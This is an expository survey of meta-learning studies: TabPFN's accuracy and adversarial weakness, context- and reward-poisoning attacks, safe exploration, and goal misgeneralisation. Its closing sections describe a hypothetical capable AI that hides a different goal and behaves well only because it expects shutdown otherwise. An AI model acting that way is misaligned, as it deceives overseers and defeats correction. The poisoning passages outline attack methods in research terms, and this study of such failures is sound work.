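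TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average to learn from a table and predict its categories, and was more accurate than rivals tuned for four hours. The 2.8 seconds exclude TabPFN's two weeks of training, which happen only once. TabPFN is slower than CatBoost at making many separate predictions from the same table. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, it takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while CatBoost takes 0.0002 seconds.

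Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes the newest version in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). This version accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, and the company reports that the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks. One of these is BeyondArena, which members of the company and other researchers introduced in *Beyond IID* (2026). It contains 142 real datasets, picked by hand from 1,128 candidates.

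The original BeyondArena results, which predate TabPFN-3.5, cover three models of TabPFN's kind and eight conventional methods. At least one of the three clearly beat every conventional method on half of the datasets, and at least one tied with the best conventional method on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Several of the researchers had helped to develop TabPFN or one of its rivals, so the benchmark isn't fully independent, although the team openly reported these models' weaknesses.

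Medical comparisons have been less favourable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found what its title states. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did slightly better than XGBoost on four of eight medical datasets and worse on the other four. The largest differences were on two collections of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU, where TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and 0.759 against XGBoost's 0.819 and 0.792.

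### How unfamiliar is a real table?

The real datasets used to test TabPFN were new to it and did not come from the random generator, but tests on them are not necessarily out-of-range tests. Hollmann and colleagues designed the generator to cover the situations they expected in real tables, and they chose its settings according to how well the trained networks did on a separate collection of real datasets.

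It is hard to tell how much a real table differs from the artificial ones used to train TabPFN, because nobody knows the exact mechanism that produced the real table. There is some evidence of a gap. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued TabPFN's training on real tables, which improved its results on 29 other datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables. Mixing generators can help, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) cites a finding that the generators should differ from one another and that each should produce varied tables.

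Table size is a cleaner test of whether TabPFN generalises beyond its training range. It was trained on tables with at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns, yet it did well on real tables with several times as many rows and columns.

BeyondArena's grouped datasets were harder. Their new rows come from a source that is missing from the labelled rows, such as another hospital or country, so the labelled rows are a poor guide to the new ones. In the benchmark's analysis, grouping still put TabPFN and similar models at a disadvantage after allowing for table size and several other properties.

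Prior Labs responded by training TabPFN-3.5 on more realistic artificial tables in which the rows with hidden labels belong to a different group from the rows with visible ones. The new version, which also had a larger network, came much closer to the best conventional methods on grouped data and matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in the test, because Prior Labs let TabPFN see each row's group in some datasets where the benchmark normally removes it. Any gain from the new tables came from widening the range of the training data, not from TabPFN coping with data outside that range.

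Ordinary real tables are therefore best seen as a mild out-of-range test, which TabPFN passes convincingly.

### Attacks on the row to be predicted

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked the second version of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They used three datasets: 1.2 million loans, 11,430 web addresses (half of them phishing sites), and the records of 91,713 intensive-care patients. The two models could read at most 10,000 labelled rows, so the researchers gave them a sample of each larger dataset.

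The attacker knows the model's weights and all the labelled rows but can change only the row the model must classify. The changed row must be within a distance of 0.5 of the original and still make sense. For example, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address, and a loan applicant can't change details that the lender controls. The attack first follows the model's gradients, as the attacks on photographs did, and if that fails, it tries a slower evolutionary search.

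The researchers attacked only rows from the class of interest, such as phishing addresses and loans that would go unpaid. These are the percentages that each model recognised before and after the attack. XGBoost and random forest use decision trees, while STG and TabNet are neural networks that each dataset's users train in the ordinary way:

| Model | Loans: clean / attacked | Web addresses: clean / attacked | Intensive care: clean / attacked |
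|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 9.1 | 79.7 / 5.5 |

TabPFN was about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier than STG. Its lower scores on unattacked loan and intensive-care data partly reflect where it draws the line between the classes. On a measure that also counts false alarms, it was close to XGBoost on the loan data and slightly ahead on the intensive-care data.

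A real attacker would probably know less. When Djilani and colleagues prepared the attack using a tenth of TabPFN's labelled rows, TabPFN still recognised 46.0% of the bad loans and 62.2% of the phishing addresses. On the intensive care data it recognised 36.9%, so the attack was nearly as effective there as with full knowledge.

A newer version, TabPFN-2.5, had the same weakness. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested it, TabICL and XGBoost on records of network traffic, some of it malicious. They compared each attack with random noise of the same maximum size, which shows how much of the damage comes from choosing the change carefully. On one dataset, the share of rows where TabPFN-2.5 changed its answer was up to 54 percentage points higher under attack than under noise. For XGBoost, the difference was up to 52 points. The researchers didn't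 check whether the altered records could correspond to real traffic.

### Good on average, weak in the worst case

TabPFN handles random noise in tables well. Hollmann and colleagues multiplied 2% of the cells in a table by random numbers and found TabPFN no more vulnerable than competing methods. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's accuracy also stays high when a table contains irrelevant columns or wrong labels.

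An attack is different because the attacker picks the worst change available. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer for one in every thousand permitted changes to a row. Random changes would cause an error 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can find the bad change would cause one every time. TabPFN's outer loop minimised the average loss over artificial tables, so rare mistakes added almost nothing to that loss. Even a model that made perfect Bayesian predictions for those tables could be vulnerable to attack, because the tables were generated without an attacker.

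Learning to predict unfamiliar tables accurately didn't, by itself, make TabPFN robust to attack. The experiments don't show that meta-learning makes a model more fragile, since XGBoost did no better overall. They also can't show how TabPFN would behave if its outer loop had included attacked rows from the start.

Adversarial training for these models can also mean training on tables chosen to be difficult. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) adjusted the generator during further training so that it produced more artificial tables that were difficult for TabPFN. This raised TabPFN's average normalised score by up to 6%. The method is similar to GROOVE's search for useful levels, and it protects against hard tables, not against tampering with a row.

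### Putting attacked examples into the context

TabPFN learns each task from its context, so a user can try to defend it against attacks by changing the context instead of the model's weights. Djilani and colleagues' defence divides the labelled rows into five parts. It attacks the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context, then replaces those rows with the attacked versions and keeps their correct labels. It does this for each part in turn and repeats the whole process up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the original row, so the total change to a row never exceeds a distance of 0.3.

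They compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which leaves the context clean and adjusts the weights. These are TabPFN's results against the full attack:

| Defence | Loans: clean / attacked | Web addresses: clean / attacked | Intensive care: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 62.7 / 12.0 | 97.2 / 31.2 | 73.3 / 31.1 |
| Attacked context | 60.4 / 41.2 | 96.2 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 51.5 |

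The attacked context helped a lot and lowered accuracy on clean rows only slightly. This is surprising because a MAML learner in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment gained almost nothing from adapting to attacked photographs. Djilani and colleagues suggest that models like TabPFN depend more on their context than on their weights on a new task. MAML, by contrast, relies mostly on the features it starts with.

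The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, which changed the weights in very small steps. The fine-tuning also used only the dataset at hand, whereas adversarial training in the outer loop would use attacked rows from many different tables.

When the researchers built the context using only the gradient part of the attack, TabPFN recognised 94.7% of the phishing addresses under the gradient part alone, but 25.9% under the full attack, almost the same as with no defence.

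Conventional networks with adversarial training often did better still. Under the full attack, one such network, TabTransformer, recognised 69.9% of the bad loans and 65.2% of the intensive-care cases, but only 52.9% of the phishing addresses. Others were less consistent. For example, adversarially trained STG recognised only 16.7% of the bad loans even without an attack.

Attackers can also tamper with the context. Nassiri and colleagues altered ten of the 2,000 labelled rows by setting a few columns to an extreme value and labelling the rows as harmless. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% to 100% of malicious traffic with the same alteration as harmless, depending on the dataset. Even with more altered rows, its accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed above 99%, so a user who checked only that accuracy wouldn't have noticed the attack.

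## Whether a gain on one problem carries over to the others

TabPFN became accurate on new tables without becoming hard to fool. To find out whether that separation is typical, we can compare what each outer loop rewarded with what the trained system could then do:

| System | What the outer loop rewarded | Dangers or attacks in training | Grade of test | Main baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
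| RL² | Total reward over all episodes | None | Within-range, plus larger mazes | Hand-designed bandit methods | Slightly better on short runs, worse on the longest runs with many arms |
| ORBIT, by Lin and colleagues | Number of successful attempts | None beyond losing an attempt | New-family | Ordinary training on the same games | 59% against 21% on Mastermind, 55% against 45% in the maze |
| SCARED, by Moeini and colleagues | Reward, minus a penalty for going over the cost budget | Obstacles and speed limits | Out-of-range layouts, within-range speed limits | Safe AD and two methods that update weights | More reward and less cost with experience, but early collisions |
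| The agent of Ni and Kamgarpour | Reward, with a safety limit on every training task | Every danger in the test | Within-range | Three other safe methods | All stayed safe, and this one had half the regret of the next best |
| DiscoRL | Reward earned by the agents it trained | Only what lowers a game's score | New-family | Hand-designed update rules | As good or better on several new benchmarks |
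| Few-shot image learners | Accuracy after adapting | None | Within-range, plus birds | Ordinary training with a new last layer | Similar on familiar images, mostly worse on birds |
| Adversarial querying | Accuracy on attacked images after adapting | Small colour changes | Within-range, same attack | Ordinary adversarial training | 31.5% against 25.3% under attack for R2-D2 |
| TabPFN | Accurate predictions on artificial tables | Noise and missing cells, no attacks | Mild out-of-range | Tuned decision-tree programs | More accurate on small tables, about as easy to fool |

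Most of these studies tested systems only on the problem they were trained for, so they don't show whether a gain carried over. Three of the systems were tested on a problem that their outer loops hadn't directly rewarded. The few-shot image learners and TabPFN were easy to fool with adversarial inputs, and DiscoRL's rule explored no better than methods that rely on random actions.

SCARED comes closest to handling several of these problems at once, but its outer loop penalised collisions, so the agent's cautious behaviour was not a by-product of learning to explore.

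### Harm that the score leaves out

An outer loop shapes only what it scores, and the two-armed machine lets us put a number on the consequences. A learner that tries the unknown arm once averages 6.15 points, while one that never tries it gets 5. Now suppose that pulling a dud also causes harm worth $C$ points. Seven machines in ten have a dud, so trying the arm is worthwhile only if

$$6.15-0.7\,C>5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad C<\frac{1.15}{0.7}\approx1.64.$$

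If the outer loop subtracts the harm from the score, it will train the learner to stop exploring once $C$ passes this level. If it doesn't, the learner will try the arm however large $C$ is. With $C=5$, the learner scores 6.15 on average, but its true value is $6.15-3.5=2.65$, about half of what it would get without trying the arm.

In this case, a learner that explores better does more harm. In Norman and Clune's experiments, RL² sometimes learned not to explore at all, and a learner with that fault would do no damage on this machine. Correcting the fault without counting the harm would lower the learner's true value from 5 to 2.65.

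Counting the harm doesn't guarantee caution either, because the expected reward can outweigh the penalty. If the player gets 100 pulls instead of ten, a good arm is worth much more, and trying the unknown arm gains 14.65 points on average before any harm is subtracted. The learner would then accept a harm of up to about 20.9 points per dud. A penalty that produces caution in short tasks can therefore fail to produce it in long ones. A limit on expected harm, like SCARED's, avoids this problem because it stays the same however much reward is available.

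### Dangers missing from the training tasks

A correct score is of little use if the danger hardly ever occurs in training. Suppose that the outer loop subtracts 5 points for each harmful pull, but only one dud in ten is harmful on the training machines. The average penalty for trying the unknown arm is then

$$0.7\times0.1\times5=0.35,$$

so the learner scores 5.80 by exploring and keeps the habit. On machines where every dud is harmful, the same habit is worth 2.65. The designers gave the harm its proper weight, but the training machines were too gentle.

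Training doesn't have to include the exact danger the learner will meet. If harmful duds had a red light, and the light also appeared on enough training machines, the learner could learn to avoid any arm with a red light, even on machines it had never seen. If the light never appeared in training, the learner would have no reason to treat it as a warning.

Training on a wide variety of tasks is not enough to teach an agent to explore safely. AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, but a mistake in any of them could only reduce its reward. It therefore got a lot of practice at experimenting but had no reason to treat any experiment as too dangerous to try.

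### Poor results on the hardest tasks

TabPFN's good average accuracy hid its weakness to attack, and an average can also hide poor results on whole tasks. A learner that falls 1 point short of the best possible score on 35 tasks and 20 points short on a 36th has an average shortfall of about 1.5 points. An outer loop that minimises the average shortfall will select it over a learner that is 2 points short on every task, even though the first learner's largest shortfall is ten times as big.

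A real meta-learner, PEARL, had uneven results of this kind on tasks from within its training range. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) examined PEARL on tasks that each required moving the simulated robot Ant at a target velocity. The training targets were spread evenly between −3 and 3 in each of two directions. PEARL came much closer to the best possible reward at low speeds than at high ones, although it had trained on both.

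Their own method, AdMRL, looks for the hardest tasks and trains on those. The agent learns a model of how its body moves, which it can use to work out good behaviour for any target. Let $\phi$ stand for the model's weights and $\psi$ for the task. If $R^*(\psi)$ is the highest reward possible on the task and $R(\phi,\psi)$ is what the agent earns by relying on its model, the goal is

$$\min_\phi\;\max_\psi\;\big[R^*(\psi)-R(\phi,\psi)\big].$$

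In each round of training, the agent practises on one task and improves its model, and then the algorithm calculates how to change the task to widen the gap in brackets. After 10 or 20 rounds, the agent has practised mostly where its model was weakest.

The researchers compared AdMRL with versions of the same agent that trained on randomly chosen tasks. AdMRL had a smaller gap on the worst tasks in the range, and also on targets outside it, with speeds of up to 5 in each direction. The gain carried over modestly, since training for the worst case also improved generalisation. The hardest training tasks were at the edge of the range, so they were the most similar to the tasks outside it.

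The method depends on knowing a lot about the tasks. Only the reward changed from one task to the next, while the robot's body and the physics stayed the same. The agent also received the exact formula for each task's reward, which PEARL did not. Lin, Thomas and colleagues say that even defining the worst case is hard without a known family of rewards.

They also expect that training for the worst case will reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure, but they didn't measure harm. Their worst case is the hardest task in the family when no one has tampered with it. An attacker who tampers with the agent's inputs could produce situations outside the family.

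### A learner that followed the wrong guide

In one experiment, an efficient way of exploring caused an agent to fail. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that another team had trained in a simulated 3D world. It had to visit several coloured spheres in the right order, which changed at random between episodes. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see its rewards and penalties so far.

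During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone. This was a sensible way to explore because it avoided the penalties for trying different orders.

The researchers then introduced a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a total of 0 or 1, so the agent did far worse than if it had learned nothing. It could have noticed the penalties and started exploring on its own, but it had probably had little practice at this because its earlier partner was reliable.

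The designers had rewarded the right thing throughout, but in training, following the partner earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal.

They contrast this with an ordinary loss of competence. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the agent that could still find its way around kept collecting penalties.

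Better generalisation can make an agent more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned model of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

An inner loop can also learn the wrong goal from the examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples in which working out a sum required first asking for the values of two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. It had evidently learned to ask at least one question before answering, which fitted every example.

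More varied training can prevent this kind of failure. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. A version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. A version trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

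The agent with the misleading partner might also have learned when to trust a guide if it had trained with unreliable ones. But designers have to think of the right variation before training, and many things stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing.

We can't tell from these experiments how common the problem is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence, because its developers trained it for a different purpose.

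### Learners whose rewards are false

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović trained an agent to withstand attackers that falsify its rewards. They compared it with an agent trained only to explore, which directly tests whether good exploration brings robustness.

Both were versions of a transformer called DPT (Decision-Pretrained Transformer). In the outer loop, it was trained on records of play from many gambling machines to identify the best arm on each. On a new machine, it chose arms using the record of its own pulls, with its weights fixed.

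The attacker could falsify 40% of the rewards by adding or subtracting a set amount for each arm, and incurred a penalty if the changes exceeded a size limit.

The figures below are the average reward lost over a run, compared with always pulling the best arm. The first kind of machine had five independent arms and allowed 500 pulls, so random play would lose about 167. The second had ten arms with linked payouts, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. Each attacker had trained against the method in its row.

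| Method | Independent arms: honest / false rewards | Linked arms: honest / false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 / 59.4 | 3.4 / 71.4 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 / 24.2 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 / 88.1 | 3.5 / 35.2 |
| UCB designed to resist false rewards | 15.8 / 82.5 | 2.9 / 35.4 |

On the independent arms, the ordinary DPT lost less to its attacker than either version of UCB, although it had never trained against an attacker. Learning to explore may have made it slightly more robust. A model that has learned which payouts are likely may be able to discount implausible ones, and the researchers give this as part of the reason adversarial training succeeded.

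The gain did not carry over to the bandit with linked arms, where the ordinary DPT did about as well as UCB with true rewards but lost twice as much with false ones. Adversarial training helped on both kinds of bandit, so the reliable gain came from including attacks in the outer loop.

Even this robustness carried over only partly from one kind of attack to another. On the independent arms, the adversarially trained learner lost between 24 and 30 points to attackers that had trained against other methods. But it lost 38.7 points when the false rewards were random, slightly more than the ordinary DPT did.

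Attackers that could watch the learner's pulls and adjust did much more damage. In a longer version of the experiment, a learner trained against fixed attacks lost 22.8 points to a fixed attack but 88.1 to an attacker that adjusted. The ordinary DPT lost 97.9 to the same attacker, so training against fixed attacks gave little protection. Training against attackers that adjust reduced the loss to 37.1. But this learner lost 21.3 points even when no rewards were corrupted, compared with 12.1 for the ordinary DPT, though its results varied widely between runs.

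### Training for several problems at once

If an outer loop shapes only what it scores, designers could have it score everything they care about. The evidence doesn't rule this out, and some experiments have already trained for two problems together. SCARED trained for both reward and low cost, and the adversarially trained DPT for both exploration and resistance to false rewards.

These combinations usually had drawbacks. Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested DPT in a small grid with two hidden goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Adversarial training raised the total reward from 144 to 242 when the rewards shown were false, but lowered it from 307 to 267 (13%) when they were accurate. Similarly, SCARED rarely reached its goal when its cost budget was very small.

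Better training methods may reduce such losses, but theory suggests they can't always eliminate them. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that for some collections of tasks, the minimum experience any algorithm needs on a new task grows at least as fast as $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the margin by which some policy can stay safe on all the tasks. Halving the margin therefore at least quadruples this minimum. Without a safety requirement, the corresponding limit doesn't depend on $\xi$.

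A method that solves one problem can make an agent vulnerable to attack. SCARED avoids places where it has recorded a collision, so someone who could falsify its cost signal might be able to keep it away from the goal by reporting collisions on every route, or lead it into obstacles by hiding real collisions. Moeini and colleagues didn't test false costs, and they warn that their method does not remove the risk in adversarial conditions.

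Training for everything together would also require all that the separate methods need. DPT needs the best action during training, SCARED needs a signal for every kind of harm, and AdMRL needs a formula for the reward in each task. Designers can supply all of this in a small grid, but doing so would be much harder in a simulation of a hospital or a busy street, where they may not know the best action or every way of doing harm.

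### What evolution had to pay

Clune's argument from evolution is somewhat persuasive here, because animals are the best evidence that one learning system can handle all four problems reasonably well. Many animals are curious but careful, cope with unfamiliar places, and are fairly hard to fool.

Evolution selected for caution directly, not as a by-product of curiosity. An animal that fell off a cliff, ate a poisonous berry or walked up to a camouflaged predator left fewer offspring. The dangers were part of the training tasks, and all of them affected the score. Some were also adversaries, since predators and parasites evolved too. Evolution is therefore an argument for training on all the problems together, and gives little reason to expect a gain on one to spread to the rest.

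The robustness that evolution produced also has gaps. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Like the agent that followed the wrong partner, the bird is good at what it is doing, but the cuckoo exploits that skill.

Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years, and it shaped animals' responses to danger in large part through the deaths of other animals. Nobody would accept an outer loop that worked this way with real robots among people. Failures in a simulator harm no one, but a simulator contains only the dangers that its designers put in or that follow from its rules.

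It may also be very hard to build a simulation that is rich enough. Evolution took place in the natural world, and the complexity of that world probably mattered to what evolution produced. A simulated kitchen might have accurate floors and cupboards but no wet patches, frightened pets or children hiding behind doors.

The best reply to doubts about whether gains carry over is that wider training has helped. DiscoRL's rule improved when it trained on more environments and harder ones, and training without monsters stopped an agent from hoarding shields. Designers could keep adding whatever turned out to be missing from training. This works well when a failure does little harm and somebody notices it, but when the danger is catastrophic, the first failure may itself be the catastrophe.

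A rich simulation with a correct score could still produce a learner with unintended goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even when designers specify the goal perfectly, and gives the example of an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level in training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented this in the coin game. Evolution led to a similar mismatch, since it selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

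The concern is greater for a very capable learner. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems, one that does its task as intended and another that has a different goal but behaves well because it expects its designers to shut it down otherwise. Both behave identically in training, so an outer loop that scores only behaviour can't distinguish them, and adding more kinds of good behaviour to the score might not help. Nothing in the experiments on grids, bandits and image collections suggests that those learners were hiding a different goal.

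One proposed remedy is to keep several models that all fit the training data and have the system ask a person whenever they disagree. A model that had learned to follow the partner and a model that had learned to find the right order would have disagreed soon after the first penalty, and the agent could have stopped then. It is hard to decide how much disagreement should prompt the system to ask, because a system that waits for all its models to agree may hardly ever act.
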